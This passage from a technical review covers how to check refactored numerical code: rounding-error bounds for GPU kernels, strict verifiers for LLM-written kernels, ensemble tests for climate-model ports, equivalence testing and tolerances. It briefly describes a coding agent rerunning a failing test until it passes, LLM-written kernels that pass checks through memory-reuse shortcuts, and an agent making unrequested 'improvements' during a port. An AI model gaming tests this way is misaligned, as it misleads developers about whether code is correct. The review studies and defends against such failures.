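numoracle calculates how much error is legitimate for each element of each output, using the rounding analysis described earlier. The developer first writes a short reference program and annotates it with a precision plan. The plan specifies the format to which each intermediate result is rounded and the format in which each sum accumulates. It leaves open the order of additions and the way the kernel divides the work into blocks, because correct kernels may differ in these.

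The tool runs the reference program in double precision on the same input as the kernel. Alongside each value v, it tracks how far a correct kernel could be from v at that point. The error has a part D that may always push in the same direction, and random parts that can cancel. The final limit for each output element is

B = D + min(W, λR), where λ = √(2 ln(8N/δ))

W is the combined size of the random parts in the worst case, where none of them cancel, and R is their combined size if they partly cancel. N is the number of output elements, and δ is the accepted probability of a false alarm per kernel call, normally one in a million. With a million outputs, λ is about 7.7. The kernel passes this check if every output o satisfies |o − v| ≤ B.

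Deciding which errors can cancel is the hard part. Shi's example multiplies each of 4,096 ones by 1 + 3/512 and adds the products. Rounding 1 + 3/512 to bfloat16 gives 1 + 4/512, an error of 1/512. Every product contains this error, so the total is off by exactly 8. Treating the 4,096 errors as independent would set the limit at 1.42 and reject every correct kernel. numoracle records that the errors share a source and sets the limit at 17.1.

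numoracle also checks the final rounding. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 can store only whole numbers. Suppose the exact answer is 200.7 and earlier steps can shift it by at most 0.1. Any correct kernel then stores 201. A kernel that cuts off the fraction stores 200, which is within one unit roundoff (0.39%) of the exact answer and could pass an ordinary tolerance. numoracle rounds both ends of the range 200.6 to 200.8, gets 201 for both, and so rejects 200.

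#### How well it works

Shi tested 13 operations from Liger-Kernel, vLLM and Unsloth, another training library, on two models of GPU. On each, numoracle raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs. Most of these used variants of the kernels with harmless changes, such as a different block size or order of addition, which makes them a good imitation of refactoring. On one of the GPUs, the tool also detected 116 of 124 mutants:

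| Rule | Mutants detected (of 124) | False alarms in 3,600 runs of unmodified kernels |
|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 116 | 0 |
| Formula proposed for AMD's aiter library | 83 | 646 |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 76 | 208 |
| PyTorch defaults | 59 | 1,210 |

The study counts a mutant as detected only if the same rule accepts the correct kernel on the same input. The PyTorch defaults rejected every run of the correct vLLM kernels, so they count as detecting none of the mutants of those kernels. The fixed rules also used the less accurate PyTorch reference, as they do in the libraries' own tests.

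Shi therefore tried stronger competitors, including a set of tolerances chosen for the Liger kernels with full knowledge of the test runs and the mutants. It detected 52 of the 53 Liger mutants without a false alarm, while numoracle detected 50. So a fixed tolerance can do just as well on inputs like those it was tuned on. But on rows close to zero, the same tolerances rejected 70% of correct runs, while numoracle rejected none. Shi also tried 400 configurations tuned without such knowledge. None of those that kept false alarms to 1% on every group of Liger inputs caught more than 31 of the 53 mutants.

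The tool also detected the vLLM memory bug in all 120 runs, while a tolerance of 0.01 detected it in 75. On some sequence layouts, the tool rejected the repaired kernel in 83 of 90 runs. These rejections were correct because the kernel had a second fault, which the developers fixed later.

Three of the eight missed mutants put a small safety constant in the wrong place, which changes typical outputs by only about one part in a million. numoracle caught all three on rows close to zero, so even a good tolerance needs suitable inputs to catch faults.

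#### What it assumes

The one-in-a-million false-alarm rate holds only within a mathematical model that assumes rounding errors average out to zero, and 33,960 clean runs are too few to confirm the rate. The mode that drops this assumption still detected 50 of the 53 Liger mutants, although it flagged fewer individual runs. Shi also relies on the GPU's mathematical functions staying within certain error limits. A calibration run of under a minute tests this on each new GPU or compiler version, but cannot prove it.

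The tool returns "inconclusive" if a value might overflow or leave a function's valid range. On inputs with an unusually wide range or a large offset, it did so in 634 runs per GPU, or 3.7% of the runs with shifted inputs. In all of them, the calculated error range extended beyond what half precision can hold, so the tool couldn't rule out an overflow.

The precision plan can also be wrong. During development, one plan described a 16-bit product as 32-bit and caused a false alarm. The opposite mistake would let a less accurate candidate pass. The references for Liger took 10 to 29 lines each, so a person can review them. The check usually takes about 80 times as long as the kernel, but only 5 to 14 milliseconds on the faster GPU.

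### Checking a program in parts

Faults are harder to detect in the output of a large program because later steps can mask them. Du and colleagues planted mutants, which are small deliberate code changes, in 48 complete neural networks. The official inputs failed to expose 90% of the mutants in VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, but only 11% in ResNet-18, which repeatedly rescales its values. Some of the undetected mutants may be harmless, so these percentages are upper limits on the share of real faults missed.

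For two networks, KernelBench's own 32-bit reference differs from a double-precision run of the same code by more than the tolerance, in one case by up to 0.74. A correct kernel could therefore fail the check, so scores on these two problems don't show whether a kernel is correct.

Checking each component separately makes a fault less likely to go unnoticed. *MKEvolve* (Yoo, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a PyTorch module into parts, has a language model write a kernel for each part, and compares each kernel with the PyTorch code it replaces. The system also tests the assembled program. If the parts pass but the whole fails, or the reverse, it goes back to treating the module as one piece.

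Testing the whole is necessary because a later step can magnify an error that was acceptable where it arose. Yoo and colleagues note that the errors of the parts limit the total error only under certain assumptions. With Claude 4.5 Opus, their method produced accepted kernels for 94% of 50 complete networks, compared with 88% when the model searched for one large kernel. A kernel was accepted if it passed on five random inputs of one shape with a tolerance of 0.0001, so each component check has the blind spots already described. For someone reviewing an agent's refactoring, the main benefit of component checks is that a failure points to a particular component.

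### Checks without a tolerance

Some faults can be detected without a tolerance, using an exact comparison such as checking that two runs on the same input give identical bytes. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, built twelve checks, some of them tolerance-free. They ran the ten that applied on 2,638 kernels from a public collection, all written by a language model and accepted by the system that produced them.

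At least one check failed for 62.1% of the kernels, and 1,043 kernels (39.5%) failed in a way that no tolerance could excuse:

| Exact failure | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Returned an ordinary number where the reference gives NaN or infinity | 868 |
| Gave different output when repeated | 126 |
| Failed to run | 62 |
| Reused the memory of an earlier result | 25 |
| Caused a GPU error during the checks | 16 |

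The first row accounts for most of the total. Without it, the share falls from 39.5% to 8.7%, and the share failing any check falls from 62.1% to 42.9%. The headline figure therefore depends on whether the check in that row is fair.

The check scatters NaN and infinite values through the input and requires them to appear in the output wherever the reference produces them. A ReLU kernel can fail simply because it uses C's fmaxf(x, 0), which returns 0 when x is NaN, while PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN.

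Shah and Shrestha argue that every kernel in the collection is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module, so a difference like this changes behavior. It also matters in practice, because when a calculation goes wrong during training, NaN values usually spread and somebody notices. The researchers found two bugs in their own code this way, one near step 250 of a training run. A kernel that replaced NaN with an ordinary number would have let training continue on corrupted data.

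However, the original tests contained no such inputs, and the researchers acknowledge that a kernel's author may never have intended to support them. The disagreement is again about the input domain. The check is fair for a refactored function in a training library, where NaN can reach it, but it raises false alarms if the function's callers already reject NaN and infinity, because those inputs are then outside the domain. The 39.5% figure greatly overstates how many of these kernels would give wrong answers on ordinary data.

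The remaining 8.7% is also open to dispute. More than half of it comes from kernels whose output varies between runs, which can happen even with a correct parallel sum. Users who need reproducible results will count this variation as a fault, but others may not. Excluding those kernels leaves 103, or 3.9%, and Shah and Shrestha concede that some of the 62 that did not run may have failed because of the test setup.

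The researchers defend their checks by noting that seven of their own kernels passed, although they had used six of those to set the thresholds. They also examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 broken, eight dependent on the choice of tolerance, and seven outside the scope of the test.

KernelBench's check accepted 1,487 kernels that Shah and Shrestha's rejected, while theirs accepted only 14 that KernelBench's rejected. We can't tell from this imbalance whether the extra strictness is justified. A check that is stricter in every respect accepts a subset of what the looser one accepts, so all the disagreements would go one way. Shah and Shrestha are therefore wrong to say that a merely stricter check would disagree in both directions.

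The exact checks are still worth running because they require few resources and find faults that comparing numbers can miss. One matrix multiplication kernel in the collection returned the same block of memory on every call, so each result was correct only until the next call overwrote it. The collection recorded this kernel as four times faster than the original, and the speedup came from reusing that memory.

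## How are programs with random or chaotic output compared?

A tolerance on each output works only if two correct versions give similar results when each is run once. Weather simulations, randomized algorithms and machine-learning training often don't meet this condition, so developers run each version many times and compare the distributions of the results.

### Why single runs diverge

In a chaotic program, tiny differences grow until they are as large as the normal variation in the output. One example is repeatedly applying x ← 4x(1 − x) to a number between 0 and 1. An agent might rewrite this as x ← 4x − 4x², which is the same formula in exact arithmetic. In double precision, the two versions soon round differently, by about 10⁻¹⁶. The difference then doubles with each step on average, so after 50 or 60 steps the two sequences are no closer than two unrelated ones. A worst-case rounding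 bound doesn't help, because by then it is wider than the range from 0 to 1.

Models of the atmosphere behave the same way. In *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (2015), Baker, Hammerling and colleagues changed the initial temperatures in this climate model (CESM) by about 10⁻¹⁴. Within a few simulated hours, such changes grow as large as the errors in the starting data of a real weather forecast.

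Neural network training is deliberately random. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so each seed produces a different model. Even with a fixed seed, a difference in the last digit of an early update affects every later update. The average accuracy over many seeds is much more stable than the individual weights.

### Testing for equivalence

Suppose an agent has rewritten a training program, and a developer trains several models with each version to compare their accuracy. An ordinary significance test assumes the two versions have the same average accuracy and checks whether the data contradict this. A non-significant result can mean the versions are alike, or that the developer made too few runs to tell. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) say that reading such a result as "no difference" is one of the most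 widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The developer first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference in averages that would be acceptable. The usual method, known as two one-sided tests, then tries to reject two hypotheses:

- the candidate's true average is higher than the reference's by Δ or more
- the candidate's true average is lower than the reference's by Δ or more

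Rejecting both at the 5% level shows equivalence within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. For n runs of each version, the interval is

d ± t · s · √(2/n)

where d is the observed difference in averages, s is the standard deviation between seeds, and t comes from Student's t-distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom.

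Suppose the margin is 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, the standard deviation is 0.4 for both versions, and the observed difference is 0.1. The critical value of t is 1.73 with ten runs per version and 1.94 with four.

| Runs per version | p-value of the ordinary test | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | −0.21 to 0.41 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.74 | −0.45 to 0.65 | Not shown |

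The ordinary test shows no significant difference in either case. Its p-value is higher with four runs, so treating a high p-value as evidence of equivalence would mean trusting the weaker experiment more. With four runs, the interval extends 0.55 points to each side, so even an observed difference of zero would not show equivalence.

Even if the two versions had the same average, a test with ten runs of each would show equivalence only about 70% of the time, compared with 97% for 20 runs of each. If the test fails to show equivalence, that is therefore a reason to run more seeds before rejecting the candidate.

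With 1,000 runs of each version, a difference of 0.1 between the averages would be highly statistically significant but still well within the margin. That might be acceptable for a new feature. But a refactoring should not shift the average at all, so a clearly detectable shift, even a small one, suggests that the rewrite changed the calculation, and someone should find out how.

Lakens (2017) recommends in *Equivalence Tests* that the margin be specified in advance. Otherwise a developer who has seen the interval can always pick a margin wide enough to contain it. Some fields have a standard margin. Tomek and colleagues note that for a generic drug, the 90% interval for the ratio of its average absorption to the original's must fall between 0.80 and 1.25. Software has no general standard, so each project has to choose its own margin.

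Matching averages can also hide a fault. If one training run in 20 now collapses and loses 5 points of accuracy, the average falls by only 0.25 points, which is within the margin. There is also a 60% chance that a sample of ten runs includes no collapse. The developer would need to do more runs and compare the worst results or the failure rates separately.

### The ensemble consistency test for climate models

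Climate scientists have tested this kind of comparison on a large production program. CESM had about 1.5 million lines of code in 2015. Moving it to a new computer changed its output, and the old way of checking the move was to simulate about 400 years and show the results to a senior climate scientist. Baker and colleagues replaced this with a test that needs three one-year runs of the new version:

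1. **Build a reference ensemble.** The developers run the accepted version 151 times on a trusted machine. The runs differ only in random changes of about 10⁻¹⁴ to the initial temperatures.
2. **Summarize each run.** For each of 120 atmospheric variables, they average the values over the year and over the globe.
3. **Remove the overlap between variables.** Many of the variables rise and fall together, so one change could make dozens of them look wrong. Principal component analysis converts the 120 averages into combinations that are uncorrelated across the ensemble. The test uses the first 50.
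4. **Run the new version three times,** again with slightly different initial temperatures, and calculate the same 50 components.
5. **Apply the pass rule.** A component fails in a run if it is more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's average. The new version fails if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

Baker and colleagues used simulations to choose the numbers in this rule, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. A rough calculation gives a similar rate. In a correct version, a normally distributed component fails in about 4.6% of runs, and it fails in two or more of three runs about 0.6% of the time. Three of the 50 components would rarely all fail that often in the same three runs.

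They then tried the test on 28 changes:

| Change | Cases | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or threading changes expected to be harmless | 5 | 0 |
| Parameter changes expected to alter the climate | 11 | 10 |
| Other computers that CESM supports | 9 | 3 |
| More aggressive compiler optimization | 3 | 1 |

Ten parameter changes failed clearly, with 9 to 45 failing components each. The one change that passed altered how strongly the model smooths out small-scale motion. This mainly affects extremes such as heavy rain, which an average over the whole year and globe hides.

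The three computers had borderline results, with four or five failing components each. When Baker and colleagues repeated the test on two of them, Mira and Blue Waters, some repeats passed and others failed. *Nine time steps* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that Mira passed once the fused multiply-add instruction was turned off. That instruction rounds once, while separate multiply and add instructions round twice, so the original failure did not necessarily indicate a bug.

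The reference ensemble also contained runs from only one compiler, although the developers were willing to accept others. Later work recommended an ensemble of 300 or 453 runs, split equally among three compilers. A reference ensemble needs to include every kind of variation that the tester would accept in the candidate.

The test has also found real bugs. An upgrade of the sea-ice code was supposed to leave the climate unchanged, but it failed the test on every supported machine. The failures led the developers to find several errors that tests of the ice code on its own had missed. An early form of the method exposed a bug in the cloud code that appeared only on Mira, which stores the bytes of a number in the opposite order from the other machines.

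This is still a test for a difference. A new version passes unless the data show that it is different, so passing, like a non-significant result, doesn't establish that the versions are equivalent. The parameter changes partly make up for this by showing which faults three runs can detect, as mutants do for an ordinary test suite, but most of those changes were large. *HECT* (2020), which proposes an alternative test, argues that the original test is more likely to miss real changes to the climate because it loses information before the comparison.

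#### A version that needs only nine time steps

Milroy and colleagues found that the test also works after nine time steps, or about five simulated hours. By then the tiny temperature changes have affected nearly all the variables but haven't yet hidden the effect of a bug. This version uses 350 reference runs and 108 variables, and each run takes about one-seventieth of the computing time of a one-year run.

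The short test agreed with the one-year test on all the routine changes, such as new compilers and minor code rearrangements. To study the cases where the tests disagreed, Milroy and colleagues made 30 runs of each change and applied the pass rule to all 4,060 possible sets of three runs. One change set the reflectivity of bare glacier ice to zero, which affected only 0.36% of the grid cells. The short test rejected 96% of the sets for this change, while the one-year test rejected 13%. The short test also clearly detected the smoothing change, for which the one-year test rejected only a third of the sets.

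This sensitivity can cause false alarms. A switch from one valid random number generator to another failed the short test but passed the one-year test, as the researchers wanted for a change that doesn't affect the long-term climate.

The short test can miss faults that take time to appear. Milroy and colleagues had to construct examples of such faults. In one, they set surface reflectivity to zero north of 57° latitude. The simulation starts on January 1, when that region gets almost no sunlight, so the change has little effect in the first five hours.

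They recommend running the short test first and accepting the change if it passes. If it fails, the one-year test can show whether the effect persists. If the two tests disagree, someone who understands the change has to decide whether the effect is unimportant or will take more than a year to show up.

#### Use in later models and AI-written ports

CESM's developers run the test before each new development release that changes the output. According to *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018), they also used it to check the model's move from the Yellowstone supercomputer to its successor, Cheyenne. In *The ensemble consistency test* (2025), Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues explain that other groups had not yet taken up the method, partly because it was unclear how to adapt it. They developed a general procedure and applied it to another model, MPAS.

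Researchers have since used a related comparison on code written by a coding agent. Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro (2026), in *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent*, had Claude Code port the Japanese atmospheric model NICAM to C++. The agent turned about 140,000 lines of Fortran into 35,000 lines, partly by leaving out options that the chosen configuration didn't use.

Ren and colleagues ran each version 100 times for ten simulated days and compared 59 quantities over the second half of each run. They measured how far each result was from the Fortran average, in standard deviations of the Fortran runs. For each version, 95.3% of the 5,900 results were within two standard deviations, and the two versions' distributions for individual quantities overlapped substantially.

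This is good evidence that the port has no large error in those quantities. However, Ren and colleagues judged consistency by how much the distributions overlapped instead of using CESM's pass rule. With 100 runs of each version, the 90% interval for a difference in averages would extend only about 0.23 standard deviations to each side. That was enough data for a strict equivalence test, but they did not set a margin.

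### Flaky tests in machine-learning projects

Hundreds of runs for every change are impractical for most software projects. Machine-learning projects typically train a small model once and check that a quality measure is better than a fixed bound. If the bound is too tight, the test is flaky, meaning it sometimes fails on unchanged, correct code.

In *FLEX*, Dutta, Shi and Misailovic (2021) describe a test from pyPESTO, a library for estimating the parameters of mathematical models. The test draws 1,000 random samples, measures their distance from the correct distribution, and fails if the distance is 0.1 or more. It failed in 17 of 500 runs of the same code.

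Their tool, FLEX, runs such a test at least 100 times and records the measured value each time. Because a later run could easily exceed the largest value recorded, FLEX fits a curve to the extreme values with a method hydrologists use to estimate the size of rare floods. It then picks a bound that correct code should exceed only, say, once in 1,000 runs. For the pyPESTO test, this gave a bound of 0.2, and a million further runs confirmed the estimate.

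Dutta and colleagues tried FLEX on 35 flaky tests from 21 projects. It proposed a new bound for 19 and automatic reruns for nine. The other seven already had looser bounds than FLEX would have chosen. The researchers sent 19 of the fixes to developers, who had accepted nine and rejected six when the paper appeared.

FLEX controls only false alarms. It assumes that the code is correct, so if the code already has a fault, the new bound will allow for it. Doubling the pyPESTO bound makes the test less sensitive, and FLEX doesn't measure how many faults the test would then miss. For a refactoring, the developer should therefore set the bound from runs of the reference version, and then check with a few mutants that the test still catches faults.

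Rerunning failed tests can also hide faults. If a fault makes a test fail half the time, the test will pass at least once in two attempts 75% of the time. A coding agent that reruns a failed test until it passes would eventually accept almost any intermittent fault.

### Making the program deterministic first

The developer can often avoid statistics by removing the randomness during the check. This means fixing the seed, running in a single thread and keeping the arithmetic in the same order. Both versions should then give identical output, and a single run can reveal a fault that differences between seeds would hide.

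Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues (2026) planned a project around this idea, described in *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model*. They used Claude Code to port the core of FESOM2, an ocean and sea-ice model with about 74,000 lines of Fortran, first to C and then to C++ for graphics processors. The Fortran and C versions use different compilers, so the researchers compared their statistics over five simulated years. The average difference in sea-surface temperature was 0.006 °C. They required the C and C++ versions to match bit for bit over a full simulated year on a single-threaded build. They went back to comparing statistics only on graphics processors, where the order of additions varies.

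They also told the agent to translate line by line without improving anything. An earlier attempt had failed because small "improvements" accumulated, such as replacing a lookup table with an approximate formula. Each one produced plausible output and took a long time to track down. An exact comparison exposes such a change as soon as it affects a result.

When outputs can't match exactly, testing short stretches of the program gives chaos less time to amplify small differences. Ren and colleagues fed recorded inputs to individual NICAM routines and generally required their outputs to match the Fortran to within a relative error of 10⁻¹³ or an absolute error of 10⁻¹². They also compared runs of 30 or 60 time steps. One of these comparisons showed a consistent error in the radiation reaching the surface, because the port lacked the code that sets the initial surface temperature. The tests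 of individual routines had missed this because the recorded inputs included the correct temperature.

Dutta and colleagues warn that a fixed seed can hide bugs, because the test always uses the same random values. This matters less when the reference version is available, since the developer can run both versions with 100 different seeds and require an exact match for each. This comparison fails if the rewrite draws its random numbers in a different order. In that case, the developer can keep the old order until the rest of the refactoring has passed, then change it in a separate step that needs only the statistical check.

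## What decides how much difference is acceptable?

A sound tolerance is larger than the unavoidable difference between correct versions of the code, which rounding-error analysis gives, but small enough to be harmless for the way the output is used.

Suppose an agent rewrites the routine that computes a drone's heading in radians, and the drone then flies 1,000 meters in that direction. A heading error of 0.001 radians moves the arrival point by about 1 meter. If the operator can accept 1 meter of extra error, the rewrite may change the heading by up to 0.001 radians. In general, if the later steps magnify an error by at most L, and the final result may change by at most e, the tolerance can be as large as

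τ = e/L

Here e is 1 meter and L is 1,000 meters per radian.

In 32-bit arithmetic, one rounding changes a heading near 3 radians by at most about 10⁻⁷. Two correct versions of a short, well-conditioned calculation should therefore agree to within 10⁻⁵ or so, and the tolerance for a refactoring should be close to that, well below 10⁻³. A difference of 0.0005 radians wouldn't endanger the flight, but it is too large to come from rounding, so the refactoring has probably changed the calculation.

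Neighboring half-precision numbers near 3 are about 0.002 apart, so just storing the heading in half precision can use up the whole allowance. The developer then has to keep the 32-bit version, accept a larger arrival error, or change the later steps. For example, recomputing the heading halfway through the flight would reduce L to 500.

Chaotic programs also have no gap between rounding error and the acceptable tolerance. If a difference doubles at each step, it grows by a factor L of about 10¹⁵ after 50 steps. Allowing a final error of 0.01 then requires a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁷ on the initial difference, which is smaller than the unit roundoff of double precision, about 10⁻¹⁶.

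### How strongly later steps magnify a difference

A function with a fixed limit L is called Lipschitz continuous. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) shows that many everyday programs have this property, even though they are full of if-statements. The table gives some of the paper's examples. Each input number changes by at most ε, and N is the number of edges or items.

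| Calculation | Output | Largest change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | Each position in the sorted list | ε |
| Shortest path in a network | Distance | Nε |
| Shortest path in a network | Route taken | No limit |
| Packing items within a budget, when their values change | Total value packed | Nε |
| Packing items within a budget, when their costs change | Total value packed | No limit proportional to ε |

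The value of L can also depend on the input domain. *Proving Programs Robust* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, 2011) gives eˣ as an example of a function that is continuous but not robust, because its slope grows without limit. But if x never exceeds 2, L is about 7.4.

A tester can estimate L by nudging the input to the later steps and measuring how far the result moves. This gives only a lower limit, because an untried input may be more sensitive. Chaudhuri and colleagues developed a mostly automatic analysis that can prove an upper limit, but it assumes exact real numbers. *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs* (2012) points out that a floating-point program can be discontinuous even when it correctly implements a Lipschitz function. The paper therefore loosens the Lipschitz condition to allow small jumps.

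### Thresholds and choices

No value of L works when the next step is a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a bank approves applications that score at least 0.5, and the reference version gives one applicant 0.5003. With a tolerance of 0.001, the candidate version may return 0.4995 and pass the check, even though the bank would now reject the applicant.

Suppose a program makes decisions by comparing scores to a cutoff of 0.5, and a test allows each score to change by up to 0.001. If a million scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 2,000 lie within 0.001 of the cutoff, and all of those decisions could change while every score passes. A tighter tolerance reduces that number but can't guarantee zero, so the tester should compare the decisions as well as the scores. A changed decision at 0.5003 may be due to rounding, but one at 0.7 means something else is wrong.

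Some branches don't cause a jump in the output. The absolute-value function returns x or −x depending on the sign of x, but the two branches agree at zero, so taking the wrong one near zero changes the result only slightly. The analysis by Chaudhuri and colleagues checks for this kind of agreement. It would reject a delivery charge that drops from $5 to nothing when an order reaches $50, but accept one that shrinks gradually to zero.

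Choosing between near-ties causes the same problem as a cutoff. If two routes are 10 km and 10.000001 km long, a rounding difference can change which one the program picks, so comparing the routes themselves would cause a false alarm. A better check is that the candidate's route exists and that its length is within the tolerance of the shortest route's.

Carbin, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Proving Acceptability Properties of Relaxed Nondeterministic Approximate Programs*, formalize this mix of exact and approximate requirements. They divide the conditions for an acceptable program into integrity properties, which it must satisfy to produce a result at all, and accuracy properties, which limit how far the result may be from the original program's. Three of their examples are:

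- **A search engine under heavy load** may show fewer results, but must still show the first ten, or all of them if there were fewer than ten.
- **A simulation of water** may run in parallel without locks, so some of its values vary from run to run. It must still never write outside the bounds of an array.
- **A matrix calculation** looks for the largest entry in a column, using memory that can be wrong by up to e. The entry it finds must be within e of the original program's, but it may be in a different row.

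Carbin and colleagues studied programs that deliberately trade accuracy for speed. Their distinction is just as useful for refactoring, because a single tolerance for the whole output would either loosen the array bounds or forbid the harmless change of row.

### When tiny differences mattered: training language models

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to problems, a checker scores them, and training makes the tokens (pieces of words) in good answers more likely. For speed, many systems use an inference engine to write the answers and a separate training engine to recompute the probability of every token and update the model. Both engines load the same weights and should compute the same probabilities, so they are effectively two versions of one program, but they round differently.

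Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trained a small model on 1,460 math problems chosen so that it could learn to solve them all. When the training and inference engines both used bfloat16, the standard method's accuracy peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Switching to half precision (FP16), which is eight times finer, made the mismatch between the engines over whole answers about 24 times smaller, and accuracy reached about 99%.

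An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. On one set of competition problems, the untrained model scored 62.4% in both bfloat16 and 32-bit arithmetic, and 63.1% in half precision. Rounding that did no harm when the model answered questions still harmed training, so no single tolerance would have suited both uses.

To isolate the cause, Zhong, Ling and colleagues built an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit (*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, 2026). They compared it with vLLM, a widely used engine, on a 30-billion-parameter model. With vLLM, the reward on test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280. With the matching engine, it rose to 0.534.

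The average difference per token was small, but for a few tokens the two engines' probabilities differed by a factor of almost 2.7. In one case, the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine ranked a colon higher. In other runs, the usual summary of the mismatch barely changed during the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling, so an average over all tokens was a poor warning sign.

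#### Why the size of the difference was a poor guide

Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) report in *Where Rounding Happens Matters* that training collapsed after a change that looks like a routine optimization. Compiling a model can merge several operations into one, which keeps intermediate values in 32 bits instead of rounding each to bfloat16. Training collapsed when only one of the two engines was compiled, whichever one it was, but stayed stable when both or neither were.

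Ke and colleagues then changed the training engine to round in the same places as the inference engine. Doing this only in the part of the model that encodes word positions prevented the collapse in all four models they tested, although it reduced the average mismatch in one of them by only 3.4%. Preventing the collapse therefore didn't require exact equality, or even removing most of the mismatch. They suggest that errors in different places affect the training updates differently. Their evidence comes from one family of models and two sets of math problems.

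The effect also depends on the token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the formula

k − 1 = (1 − p)(exp(ε) − 1)

where p is the training engine's probability for a token, k is that probability divided by the inference engine's, and ε measures the numerical disagreement as a difference in log-odds. For ε = 0.1, k is 5% away from 1 if p = 0.5, but only 0.1% away if p = 0.99. Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of ε hardly depends on the model's confidence. The same numerical disagreement therefore matters about 50 times more for the uncertain token.

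Near-ties make the mismatch worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. When two sub-networks score almost equally, a rounding difference can change which one the model selects. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the training and inference engines disagreed on about 10% of these selections, and that 94% of tokens had a disagreement in at least one layer. Recording the inference engine's selections and reusing them in training halved the average mismatch and made large disagreements ten times rarer, without changing the rest of the arithmetic.

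Researchers disagree about how much of the instability comes from arithmetic. *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes the mismatch as an optimization failure that develops during training, and its method prevents this by lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a numerical part, which stays roughly constant, from a part that changes as the model trains. The experiment by Zhong and colleagues is strong evidence that rounding differences can start a collapse, because only the inference engine differed. A lower learning rate may still help by reducing how strongly training amplifies these differences.

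### The intended mathematics or the old program?

A rewrite's results can be closer to the correct answer but further from the old program's output. Shi's numoracle tool has a mode for checking against each. Accuracy mode uses the intended formula as the reference. Parity mode adds chosen rounding steps from a trusted program to that reference, so the rewrite has to reproduce them.

In Shi's example from Liger-Kernel, a kernel was more accurate than the Hugging Face code it was meant to match, so the developers added the rounding step that Hugging Face used. Both versions correctly pass in accuracy mode. Parity mode should have distinguished them but could not, because its error tolerance around that rounding step was too wide. A plain comparison with the Hugging Face output did detect the difference.

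Matching the old program's output matters when other software depends on its errors. Suppose a bank's scoring routine has always returned values that are 0.02 too high, and the bank has set its cutoff at 0.52 to compensate. Correcting the routine without moving the cutoff would make the scores more accurate, but the bank would then wrongly reject everyone whose true score is between 0.50 and 0.52.

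When Ke and colleagues kept more precision only in the training engine's activation function, the average mismatch between the training and inference engines increased in two of three models, by 2% and 11%. More precision can also help. When Qi and colleagues ran only the inference engine in 32-bit arithmetic, training became stable, but inference was nearly three times slower.

For a refactoring, the old program's output is the safer default standard, because something may depend on its errors without anyone knowing. If an agent finds a more accurate formula, the developers can adopt it as a separate change after checking the software that uses the result. The intended mathematics is the better standard when the old output is mostly rounding error, as in the sum of nearly canceling numbers from Python's tutorial, because nobody could sensibly use those digits.

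### The case for allowing no difference

Some developers reject tolerances altogether. *The day a refactor passed on my laptop and failed on yours* describes equiv, a differential testing tool for single functions. An early version reported that a rewritten averaging routine behaved differently from the original on a Mac but not on a Linux machine, because the routine used a mathematical function whose result differed in the last bit between the two systems.

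The floating-point standard requires correct rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root and fused multiply-add, but only recommends it for functions such as sine, exponential and logarithm. So equiv compares exact bits when a function uses only operations that must be correctly rounded, and otherwise returns "REFUSED" with the name of the responsible operation.

Its developer considered rounding and a tolerance as alternatives to exact comparison. Rounding both results to twelve decimal places doesn't solve the problem, because two almost identical numbers can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. A tolerance changes the question from whether the behavior is the same to whether it is "close enough for my taste". With exact comparison, nobody has to agree on a threshold, and anyone can reproduce the verdict. It also removes the temptation to loosen a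 tolerance whenever a test fails. Developers of kernel libraries loosen tolerances more often than they tighten them.

Even large parallel programs can sometimes reproduce results exactly. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents GPU kernels that always add numbers in the same order, however many processors share the work. With these kernels, the training and inference engines gave identical probabilities.

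The main objection to requiring identical bits is that a reproducible failure can still be a false alarm. Reordering the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 involves only addition, so the bits will differ on every machine, but for most purposes the change is harmless. Shi argues that the freedom to reorder sums makes bit-exact testing impossible for GPU kernels. Forcing a fixed order can also slow the code, and speed is often the reason for the rewrite.

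A tolerance can be derived from a requirement rather than chosen by taste. The drone's limit of 0.001 radians follows from the operator's requirement, and another person can check the calculation. Verdicts rarely depend on the machine if the tolerance is much larger than the differences between machines. If results differ between machines by at most 10⁻¹⁵ and the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, two machines can give different verdicts only when the measured difference is almost exactly 10⁻⁶. The tool can label such cases inconclusive.

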